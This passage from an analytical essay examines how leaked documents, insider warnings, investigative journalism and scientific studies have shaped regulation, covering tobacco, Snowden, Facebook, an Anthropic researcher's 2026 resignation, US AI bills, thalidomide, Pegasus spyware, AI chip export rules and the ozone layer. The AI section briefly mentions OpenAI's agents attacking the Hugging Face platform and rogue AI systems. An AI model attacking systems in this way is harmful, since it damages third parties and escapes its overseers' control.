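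The 1998 settlement owes a great deal to the papers, which shifted the argument from smokers' choices to what the companies had concealed. It also helped that the states were suing for their own medical costs, because the companies could not argue that these plaintiffs had chosen to smoke. The papers' link to the 2009 statute is weaker. President George W. Bush's administration had threatened to veto a similar bill in 2008, and the Act passed only after Barack Obama took office. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, also supported the Act, and its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its lead.

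### Snowden: a document and a deadline

On 5 June 2013 The Guardian published a secret court order, leaked by Snowden, that required the telephone company Verizon to give the NSA its customers' call records every day. The records covered numbers, times and durations, but not what people said. Three months earlier the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, had told a Senate hearing that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans.

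The order allowed the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group and Verizon customer, to prove that the NSA was collecting its records. In February 2013 the Supreme Court had dismissed a challenge to another surveillance programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that it affected them. The ACLU sued within a week of the order's publication, and in May 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the NSA programme was illegal. The government had relied on section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let it obtain records "relevant" to an investigation, but the judges held that this could not mean everybody's records.

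The judges left the programme running because section 215 was due to expire on 1 June 2015, and Congress would have to decide what should follow. The defenders of surveillance needed a bill too, because the NSA would lose its legal authority if Congress did nothing, whereas opponents of a reform can normally win through inaction. A reform bill had fallen two votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate in November 2014. On 2 June 2015, a day after section 215 lapsed, the Senate passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it that day. The Act ended the bulk collection of telephone records from that November, after which the government had to ask companies for records connected with a particular person, account or device.

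The Act left in place much of the surveillance Snowden had disclosed. It did not end the programme that collects foreigners' emails and messages from US internet companies, under a provision known as section 702, and it did not limit the NSA's interception abroad under presidential orders. Congress renewed section 702 in 2018 and again in 2024. The telephone programme was easier to give up because an independent oversight board had found no case in which it made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation.

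Snowden's disclosure did more to bring about its result than any other in this group. Senator Ron Wyden had warned since 2011 that the government was interpreting the Patriot Act in secret, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying how, and nothing changed. After a leaked document showed what he meant, Congress acted within two years. The expiry date explains the timing better than the leak does, and the programme's low value helps explain why Congress restricted it and kept the others.

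### Facebook's studies of teenagers

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal documents before she left the company in May 2021. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories about them that September, and she testified to the Senate on 5 October. Some of the documents were studies of Instagram, which Facebook owns. The company had not given these studies to two senators who asked in August for its research on children's mental health.

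The best-known finding was that 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse. About 22% said it made them feel better, and the rest reported no effect. These percentages apply only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, not to all girls. The researchers also relied on teenagers' own views of what was affecting them, which could be wrong, and did not compare them with similar teenagers who did not use the app. Facebook also pointed out that part of the research relied on only 40 teenagers, and that for 11 of 12 problems, girls who had the problem said more often that Instagram helped than that it harmed.

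These are fair objections to treating the studies as proof of cause, but they do not rebut the charge that Facebook withheld worrying results about its own product. The documents were strong evidence of what the company knew but weak evidence of how much harm Instagram did. Evidence of the amount of harm matters more for a law on product design than for a fraud case.

The main result in Congress was the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill introduced in February 2022 that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025, and it stalled again. Critics on the left feared that officials would use it to suppress material for gay and transgender teenagers, and others objected that it would restrict lawful speech.

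Other governments went further. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms to protect children from harmful content, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Since December 2025, Australia has required the largest platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. California, Utah, New York and other US states passed laws on age checks or the feeds platforms show to minors, though courts have blocked several, mainly on free speech grounds.

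Haugen can take only part of the credit for these laws. The British government had published its draft four months before the first newspaper story, though she later testified to the parliamentary committee that revised it. In Australia, a newspaper campaign and a popular book about children and smartphones did more to bring about the age limit. Her influence is easier to trace in the American courts. A group of state attorneys general began investigating Instagram in November 2021, and in October 2023 more than 40 states sued Meta (formerly Facebook). As with tobacco, litigation gave the plaintiffs access to many more documents than the insider had taken.

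In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading people about children's safety on its platforms, and a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman who said their products had harmed her mental health. Meta said it would appeal. Five years after testifying, Haugen has helped expose the company to large damages, but Congress has not passed the law she asked for.

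### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

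Coxon claimed that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to build AI that improves itself and far exceeds human intelligence. He wrote that the people developing these systems sincerely think AI could kill everyone before the decade ends. Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* also quoted him as saying that many executives and senior researchers speak cautiously to the press but express fear in private.

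Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), confirmed part of this. He wrote the next day that Coxon was "correct" and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). But Hubinger also thought the company was trying its best, so he supported Coxon's claim about what insiders believe more clearly than the charge that the company was acting irresponsibly.

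Coxon did not publish any internal documents. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label of whistleblower because, in his view, he revealed no company secrets and only repeated in public what researchers discuss among themselves. He also did not report misconduct at Anthropic, and said in an interview that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what competition would lead to, and told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

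In NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), the presenter asked Coxon what he had seen that led him to his conclusion. Coxon said that the systems were improving quickly and that people knew little about controlling them. His only concrete example was the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July, which OpenAI had already disclosed. Coxon was working at Anthropic when it happened.

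### The reaction in Congress

Members of Congress responded more widely than they had to earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Most who called for new rules were Democrats, but some Republicans joined them. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida asked for a special session on AI. Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI on 9 September, but his questions were about the Hugging Face attack. On the same day, California enacted the first state law on independent audits of AI products, and OpenAI called for mandatory national rules. Legislators are very unlikely to have drafted the California law in response to a resignation the day before.

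The Senate's negotiations had also begun before Coxon resigned. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and had said in July that it would address "catastrophic risks" from AI. Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee would handle the bill, publicly supported legislation to address them. On the morning of 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. Less than 24 hours later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the bill faced obstacles. Senators disagreed about how far it should go, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns.

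The negotiators were considering a duty of care, which would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer for proof that it was doing so, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. Overriding state laws was risky because the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

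Thune still seemed hopeful on 23 September. *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails* (Kight, 2026) reported that he called the threats real and said President Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails. Six days later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the two parties had not agreed on the bill and his committee could not take it up until after the November election. Trump and the six technology executives signed their voluntary accord the same day.

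The election gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump, who could veto a bill, has repeatedly said that AI needs little regulation. Overriding his veto would take 67 senators and, if every member voted, 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Cruz said in WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* that he now hopes for agreement on catastrophic risk in the next Congress.

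The House has a more developed proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July. It would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The parties also disagree about how this bill should treat state laws. As introduced, it would have overridden state rules on audits and incident reports. In November its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stronger state laws in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not endorsed the change.

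By early December there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Coxon had also taken his warning to the New York City Council, which was considering its own AI bills. On 5 October he told a hearing there that a "kill switch" for rogue systems might help for a while but that frontier model development had to slow down, The Business Times reported in *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*.

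Three months is too short to call the warning a failure. The Brown & Williamson papers had not led to any restrictions after three months either. But the sequence fits Kingdon's account of attention arriving before a proposal is ready. The senators had a draft and a worried public, but they had not settled the dispute over state laws. They also had no deadline like the one in 2015, so those who disliked the draft could wait.

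### Coxon's evidence and the tobacco papers

The tobacco papers were damaging because they contradicted what the companies had said in public. AI companies have been far more open about the danger that Coxon described. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a one-in-four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly". When a chief executive discusses a risk in interviews, a plaintiff cannot easily accuse the company of hiding it.

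The closest parallel is Coxon's claim that executives are more frightened in private than they admit. If so, their emails might show it. An email rating the danger far higher than the company told regulators would be evidence of concealment, much like the 1963 memo on nicotine. It could also matter to investors, since Anthropic and OpenAI are preparing to sell shares to the public and securities law punishes companies that mislead buyers about important risks. Coxon's recollection of private conversations is no substitute for such documents, but it is a reason to look for them.

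The tobacco papers also added to a large body of medical research, which had already shown by 1994 that smoking killed people, without Brown & Williamson's files. The catastrophe that Coxon fears has not happened, so his testimony has to support the claims that the danger exists and that companies know about it. It is too weak to establish the danger alone. It has been much more effective at attracting attention, and more people read Coxon's posts in one night than could have seen the tobacco papers in their first year.

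### How far to trust an insider

People who resign in protest are probably more worried than those who stay, so their views may not represent their colleagues'. Coxon is a less obvious example than some. He was not a prominent member of the AI safety community, and a former colleague called him a "normal researcher", according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. Hubinger, who agreed with him about the danger, still works at Anthropic, and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But employees who agree with a viral warning are more likely to reply to it than those who find it silly. An anonymous survey of everyone at a company would be better evidence of what its staff believe than any number of posts.

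Insiders can also be mistaken, especially about the future. Coxon knew directly from his job how models were improving, but he knew much less about whether a future system would try to harm people, or whether governments would stop it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but questioned his claims about the future. Huang has an interest too, since Nvidia profits when companies build larger models. An insider's forecast deserves more weight when outsiders can check the reasons for it, and Coxon's best example was an incident that independent investigators could examine.

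The accusation of self-interest is weaker in Coxon's case. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. His critics instead suspect that his resignation was part of a coordinated campaign for regulations that would favour the largest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice. Some of the groups that spread his message have funders connected with effective altruism, a movement that has long campaigned on the risks of AI. Their help is a reason to examine his message, but the message could be right even if the campaign was organised.

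An insider's motives matter most when the public has to take the insider's word. Merrell Williams had sought money from Brown & Williamson before the papers became public, and a lawyer working with Mississippi later helped him buy a house. A jury might well have distrusted anything he said about the company. But the papers were genuine, and the company's own lawyers, scientists and executives had written them.

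## Investigations by journalists

Snowden and Haugen gave their documents to newspapers, whose reporters checked them and decided what to publish. Journalists also collect their own evidence by interviewing victims, comparing company filings with shipping records and asking experts to examine devices. But they cannot force anyone to testify or hand over documents, so even an accurate investigation can give a regulator little evidence to use in court.

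### How often investigations change policy

Many investigative reporters believe that their stories anger the public, which then demands reform. In *The Journalism of Outrage* (1991), Protess, Cook and colleagues tested this belief on six American investigations, on subjects including rape, police brutality and kidney dialysis. Because the reporters told them about the stories in advance, the researchers could survey the public before and after publication.

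In all six cases the story made officials act faster. But public opinion and policy did not consistently change together, as Kramer notes in *Looking at the impact of investigative journalism*, a review of the book. In most cases officials announced reforms before the last part of the story had appeared. They could do so because reporters and officials had often worked together during the investigation, and officials who took part could present themselves as part of the solution.

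Protess and colleagues counted official discussion (such as hearings), punishment of individuals, and changes to laws or regulations as separate results, so a newspaper can truthfully claim that its story had results even if no rule changed. They studied six cases, too few to show how often rules change, and had no comparison group of similar problems that reporters had ignored.

The economist James Hamilton used a far larger sample in *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), which covers thousands of stories that American journalists had entered for awards. Schiffrin (2017), in *Book aims to pin down economic return on investigative reporting*, calls it probably the most detailed study of how investigative reporting has evolved in the United States since Watergate. Hamilton also estimated the value of a few stories. After a Raleigh newspaper exposed failures in North Carolina's probation system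 in 2008, the state reformed it. He estimated that the benefits in the first year, mainly from fewer murders, were $287 for each dollar the newspaper had spent. He described investigative reporting as costly but "a bargain to society" in a passage quoted by the American Press Institute.

Reporters enter their most successful stories for awards, so the entries are a poor guide to ordinary investigations. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 investigations and five of them lead to a new rule. If it enters ten for awards, including those five, a researcher who looks only at the entries will find a success rate of 50% instead of 5%. News companies' own accounts have the same problem. USA TODAY Network's *USA TODAY Impact Report 2025* (2026) includes only stories that "made a difference".

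*The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* (2018) compares large collections of news articles with federal legislation instead of relying on prize entries. It found that changes in how the news framed a subject helped to predict later laws. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but it does not show that the coverage caused the laws, because journalists may cover a subject differently when they expect Congress to act. The study also did not separate investigations from other coverage. Individual cases are still the best way to see how a story leads to a rule, although they cannot show how often that happens.

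### *The Jungle* and meat inspection

Upton Sinclair spent seven weeks among Chicago's meatpacking workers in 1904 on an assignment for a socialist newspaper. He turned what he learned into a novel, *The Jungle*, which appeared as a book in February 1906 and described packers selling spoiled and diseased meat. Sinclair had wanted people to pity the workers, but readers were more worried about their own food.

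As a novel by a socialist, Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle* was weak evidence, and President Theodore Roosevelt distrusted its author. The Department of Agriculture, whose own inspectors worked in the packing plants, investigated and concluded that Sinclair had exaggerated. Roosevelt then sent two men from outside the department, the labour commissioner Charles Neill and the social worker James Reynolds. They confirmed most of what Sinclair had written about the filth. Roosevelt at first withheld their report, using the threat of publication against the packers' allies in Congress, then published part of it in June when a House committee tried to weaken the inspection bill. He signed the Meat Inspection Act on 30 June 1906, about four months after the book came out.

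The packers' change of mind also helped. According to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, the largest companies first opposed federal inspection, then came to see it as a way to win back customers. They supported the Act once Congress agreed that taxpayers would pay for the inspectors. The Act burdened smaller competitors more heavily, which gave the companies that Sinclair had exposed an advantage over them.

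Roosevelt signed the Pure Food and Drug Act on the same day. Campaigners had sought such a law for decades. The act punished false labels but did not require manufacturers to show that a medicine was safe before selling it.

### Thalidomide and the drug law of 1962

Doctors had already identified the harm from thalidomide when Morton Mintz of The Washington Post wrote about it. West German doctors had been prescribing the drug as a sedative since 1957, and women in many countries took it for morning sickness. In late 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia reported that mothers who had taken it were having babies with severely malformed limbs. The manufacturer withdrew it in West Germany that November. The drug affected about 10,000 children worldwide.

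Thalidomide never went on sale in the United States. Since 1938 companies had needed to show that a new drug was safe, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a doctor who had just joined the agency, received the application in September 1960. She repeatedly found the data inadequate, and each time the 60 days began again. After reading a letter in a British medical journal about nerve damage in patients, she also asked whether the drug could harm a fetus. The company withdrew its application in March 1962.

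Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in 1959, mainly about high prices, but his bill was failing by June 1962, after a Senate committee had removed many of his proposals. His staff suggested the thalidomide story to The Washington Post, and Mintz's front-page article of 15 July presented Kelsey as a heroine who had prevented a disaster. Reporters and officials then established that the company had given more than two million tablets to American doctors for supposed trials, often without proper records. The Senate passed a stronger bill by 78 votes to 0 in August, and President John F. Kennedy signed it on 10 October.

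Kefauver's staff and Mintz behaved much like the officials and reporters in the study by Protess and colleagues. Kefauver already had a bill when Mintz gave the public a victim to imagine and an official to admire.

A scandal can get a proposal adopted that addresses a different problem. This law's main new requirement was proof that a drug works, but thalidomide did work as a sedative. The final law left out Kefauver's proposals on prices. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year. Other researchers replied that innovation had slowed in other countries too.

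### The Pegasus Project: using a power that already existed

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, lets its operator read the messages on someone's phone and secretly switch on the microphone. On 18 July 2021, 17 news organisations led by Forbidden Stories, a non-profit in Paris, began publishing the Pegasus Project. They had obtained a list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's government customers had chosen as possible targets. Amnesty International examined 67 of the phones and found signs of an attack on 37. NSO denied that the list was connected to its customers' use of Pegasus. The phones were much better evidence than the list because other experts could check Amnesty's method.

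On 3 November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List of foreign organisations to which American companies may not export certain products without a licence. The listing took only three and a half months because it required no new law. Officials from several departments may list an organisation if specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it is acting against US national security or foreign policy. Such a finding is an example of a legal trigger, a finding or event defined in law in advance that allows or obliges an authority to act.

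Researchers had been documenting attacks with Pegasus since 2016, and WhatsApp had sued NSO in 2019, but the reporters connected the attacks to hundreds of identifiable journalists, politicians and activists at once. In March 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that forbids federal agencies to use commercial spyware that endangers national security or that foreign governments have misused. By then officials suspected that hackers had targeted at least 50 US government employees with such tools, which was probably a stronger motive for the order than the attacks on foreign journalists.

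At the start of 2026 NSO was still on the list and campaigning to be removed. American investors had bought control of the company the year before and appointed a former US ambassador to Israel as chairman. Trump had not revoked Biden's order, but in August 2025 his administration revived a $2 million contract between the immigration enforcement agency and Paragon, another spyware maker. Biden's officials had suspended the contract to check whether it complied with the order. A president can adopt a restriction quickly under existing powers, but the next president can cancel it or enforce it loosely just as quickly.

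In the EU, similar evidence led to much less restriction. A committee of the European Parliament investigated Pegasus for over a year, and in June 2023 the Parliament recommended common rules on spyware. The Commission did not propose a general law. A 2024 law on media freedom limits the use of spyware against journalists, with exceptions for investigations of serious crimes.

### Megaspeed and the chip rules of November 2026

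American export controls were meant to keep Nvidia's most advanced AI chips out of China, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent the chips in other countries. In 2023 the Commerce Department banned unlicensed exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the department did not expressly say whether the ban covered rented computing power. Malaysia, Singapore and their neighbours became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

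In October 2025 The New York Times reported that Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, had spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and had allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). For more than a year, the US Commerce Department did not put the company on the Entity List.

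On 29 October 2026, the Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, was a Chinese intelligence asset, and that she had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation). A second investigation, published on 7 November, found that Commerce had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips or build servers with them. Lau and colleagues write that some of these companies had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. On 8 November, Jensen Huang admitted an affair with Alice Huang, and he resigned four days later.

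The US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on rented chips on 16 November. Anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units on the US government's scale, roughly the power of 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Owners of chips already installed abroad must also get permission before they start renting them to such a customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). On 23 November the department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List.

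The evidence suggested that companies were getting around a restriction and that a rival state might gain from this. None of it was about an injury. Such evidence is enough to justify a restriction under export control law, which deals with security and foreign policy, but it would have been useless under the workplace law in the benzene case.

Even the evidence of evasion was incomplete. Reuters obtained records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed contracts, but the records do not show that any hardware reached China, according to Dnews' *Αποκάλυψη Reuters*. Unnamed sources told the Financial Times that smugglers had moved many of the processors to China over several weeks, according to NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates*. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Officials disagreed about whether Alice Huang was a spy, and the attorney general said investigators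 had not reached a conclusion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. China rejects the allegation.

### Did the reporting cause the chip rules?

The government knew about Megaspeed long before the public did. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and questioned Alice Huang in Singapore the next month, MeriTalk reports. The Justice Department later took over the criminal case. Trump was briefed on the suspicions about Huang in October 2025 and chose not to act, according to a summary of the Times' reporting in Globes' *הקשר בין הואנג למרגלת הסינית*. The investigation therefore explains why officials had evidence in November 2026, but not why they used it then.

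The proposals were not new either. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Officials are also unlikely to have written the 132-page interim rule from scratch in the 18 days after the first October story. The bill and earlier drafting probably determined much of the rule's content.

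The timing is easier to attribute to the scandal. A year earlier, the same newspaper had published a more relevant allegation about the company, that restricted chips were reaching Chinese users, and Commerce had not listed the company. The story about the affair led to a resignation, anger among senators and a public quarrel within the government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on television on 13 November that Megaspeed was still not on the list. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips* reported that his department, the Pentagon and the State Department had supported listing it for months.

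Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a conflict with China. The Commerce Department had added nobody to its blacklist since October 2025 and had held off on adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, among others, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Megaspeed scandal made further delay more embarrassing than a dispute with China.

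The comparison is imperfect because support for a listing had grown inside the government over the intervening year, and the Democrats were promising investigations after their election victory. Commerce also does not always need a scandal to act. On Sunday 31 May 2026 it closed a related gap that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips. An unsigned paper about the gap, dated two days earlier, had been circulating in Washington, according to AsiaOne's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. Closing the gap took only a notice explaining an existing requirement, which is much easier to issue than a new rule.

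The rule may be hard to defend in court. Commerce used to advise companies that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had supported the House bill apparently because it thought it needed a new statute to control that service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). A company that challenges the rule could quote that advice. Oddly, the department also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

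Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have almost no effect on Megaspeed's purchases, because Commerce left out a designation that extends the restriction to chips made abroad, and most of Nvidia's are made in Taiwan. However, Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that the listing means officials will normally refuse a licence. If so, the omission mainly leaves a gap for less powerful chips.

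### What reporters add

The most useful information journalists add to a known problem is often the name of a person or company involved. Officials can blacklist a company but not an industry's harmful practices, and readers remember a particular person better than a total. The Pegasus Project identified people whose phones had been attacked, and the Times identified a buyer and its supplier. The Times had also identified Clearview AI, then an obscure face-recognition company, in 2020. Reuters named Meta in 2025 when it published the company's internal rules for its chatbots.

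Reporters can also find facts that investigators missed or kept to themselves. In December 2026 the Times used shipping records to show that more than $800 million of Nvidia hardware had reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary after Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal block list, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued. The Times also found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on trade compliance, in an article republished by The Business Times, *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*.

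Publication also forces officials to respond at a time they did not choose, and news organisations can prepare for this. The Panama Papers, a 2016 investigation of offshore companies, led to official inquiries around the world almost immediately. Columbia Journalism Review's *The Case for Media Impact* attributes this to a carefully planned campaign by the consortium of journalists behind the investigation.

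An official finding is usually needed before a journalist's story leads to a binding rule, because an agency must be able to defend its decision with its own evidence. It cannot call a newspaper's anonymous source as a witness, but it can enter a factory or demand a company's sales records. A finding also helps politicians who distrust the journalist. In 1906, a Republican congressman could rely on Roosevelt's investigators rather than Sinclair when voting for meat inspection.

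The Department of Agriculture's first inquiry showed that it matters who makes the finding, because its officials had their own inspectors' reputations to protect. The Commerce Department is in a similar position over Megaspeed, since a thorough account would have to explain the department's own delay. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the department, and from January their party will control the committees that can demand its records.

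## Health studies and environmental measurements

Reporters can find people who fell ill after using a product, but they can rarely tell how many would have fallen ill anyway. Researchers can work this out by comparing groups of people, or the same place at different times.

### How researchers establish cause

During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, the physician John Snow compared households south of the Thames that were supplied by two water companies. One company drew from a stretch of the river full of sewage, while the other had moved its intake upstream. Both had pipes in the same streets, so their customers lived in much the same conditions. Snow counted 315 deaths per 10,000 houses with the dirty supply and 37 per 10,000 with the cleaner one.

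Snow had a measure of exposure (whose water a household drank) and a comparison group. When everyone has been exposed, researchers instead need baseline measurements from before the exposure began or changed. Their case is stronger if more exposure goes with more harm (a dose-response relation), if someone can explain how the exposure causes harm (a mechanism), and if other researchers get the same result elsewhere (replication). The statistician Austin Bradford Hill published a well-known list of such considerations in 1965 and warned against treating it as a set of fixed rules.

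The main danger is a hidden difference between the groups being compared. Coffee drinkers may get more lung cancer than other people only because more of them smoke. Researchers can adjust for the differences they have measured, but not for the rest. Random assignment solves this problem, but ethics committees would not approve a trial that exposed people to a suspected hazard such as lead, least of all children.

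Snow had no accepted mechanism to explain how water could spread cholera. Most experts blamed bad air, and Robert Koch did not announce his discovery of the cholera bacterium until 1884, according to the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001). Parish officials nevertheless took Snow's advice and removed the handle of a pump in Broad Street, where nearly all the local victims had got their water. If Snow had been wrong, removing the handle would only have made residents walk further for water.

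### The ozone layer: from prediction to treaty

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, based on chemical reasoning rather than any measured loss. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. That light splits the CFCs and releases chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂). The resulting chlorine monoxide then reacts with a free oxygen atom, which releases the chlorine (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). The chlorine can then react with more ozone, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

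In 1978 the United States banned the nonessential use of CFCs in spray cans, as *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* recounts. Nobody had yet detected damage to the ozone layer, but the ban cost manufacturers little because they could use other propellants or pump sprays, and many customers had already stopped buying aerosols. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators, air conditioners and foams, and the industry successfully resisted limits on those uses.

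In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs to eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. But by the early 1980s, according to Solomon's *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*, the best models indicated a loss of only 2% to 4% by the end of the twenty-first century. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, which called for more research but set no binding limits on CFCs.

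Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from the Halley research station. By October 1984 the ozone layer above it was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. The team had a long record of earlier measurements and had detected the change with two different instruments. They correctly blamed CFCs but proposed the wrong chemical process. The models had not predicted the loss because they included only reactions between gases. In the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter, reactions on the surface of cloud particles turn chlorine into forms that destroy ozone.

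Other scientists thought winds or solar activity might explain the hole. In 1986 researchers in Antarctica, including Solomon, found chlorine monoxide and a related compound at roughly 100 times their usual levels. The next year a research plane flew south from Chile into the hole. Its instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide and a fall in ozone in the same place, which Solomon calls the "smoking gun".

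Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the research flights were still under way. They agreed to freeze the use of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. The treaty describes these steps as "precautionary measures". In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had also declined by 1.7% to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere, where most people live. By 1990 the proof had arrived, and governments strengthened the treaty by agreeing to phase out CFCs completely. The phase-out was complete worldwide by 2010, and the hole is slowly healing, although the ozone layer will not fully recover until after 2050.

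### Why governments signed before the proof was in

DuPont, the American company that made 20% to 25% of the world's CFCs, led the industry's opposition to further limits from 1975 to 1986. It then lobbied for a binding treaty, according to Smith (1998). *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) attributes this change largely to commercial interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and a treaty would create a market for new chemicals that few other companies could make.

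This explains why DuPont preferred a treaty to an American law, which would have restricted DuPont but not its foreign competitors. According to *Du Pont*, a campaign group's account, the company told Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". But an American law was a real possibility. An environmental group had sued the EPA in 1984, and in the settlement the agency promised to decide by November 1987 whether to regulate CFCs further. Maxwell and Briscoe also give weight to this threat and to the discovery of the ozone hole.

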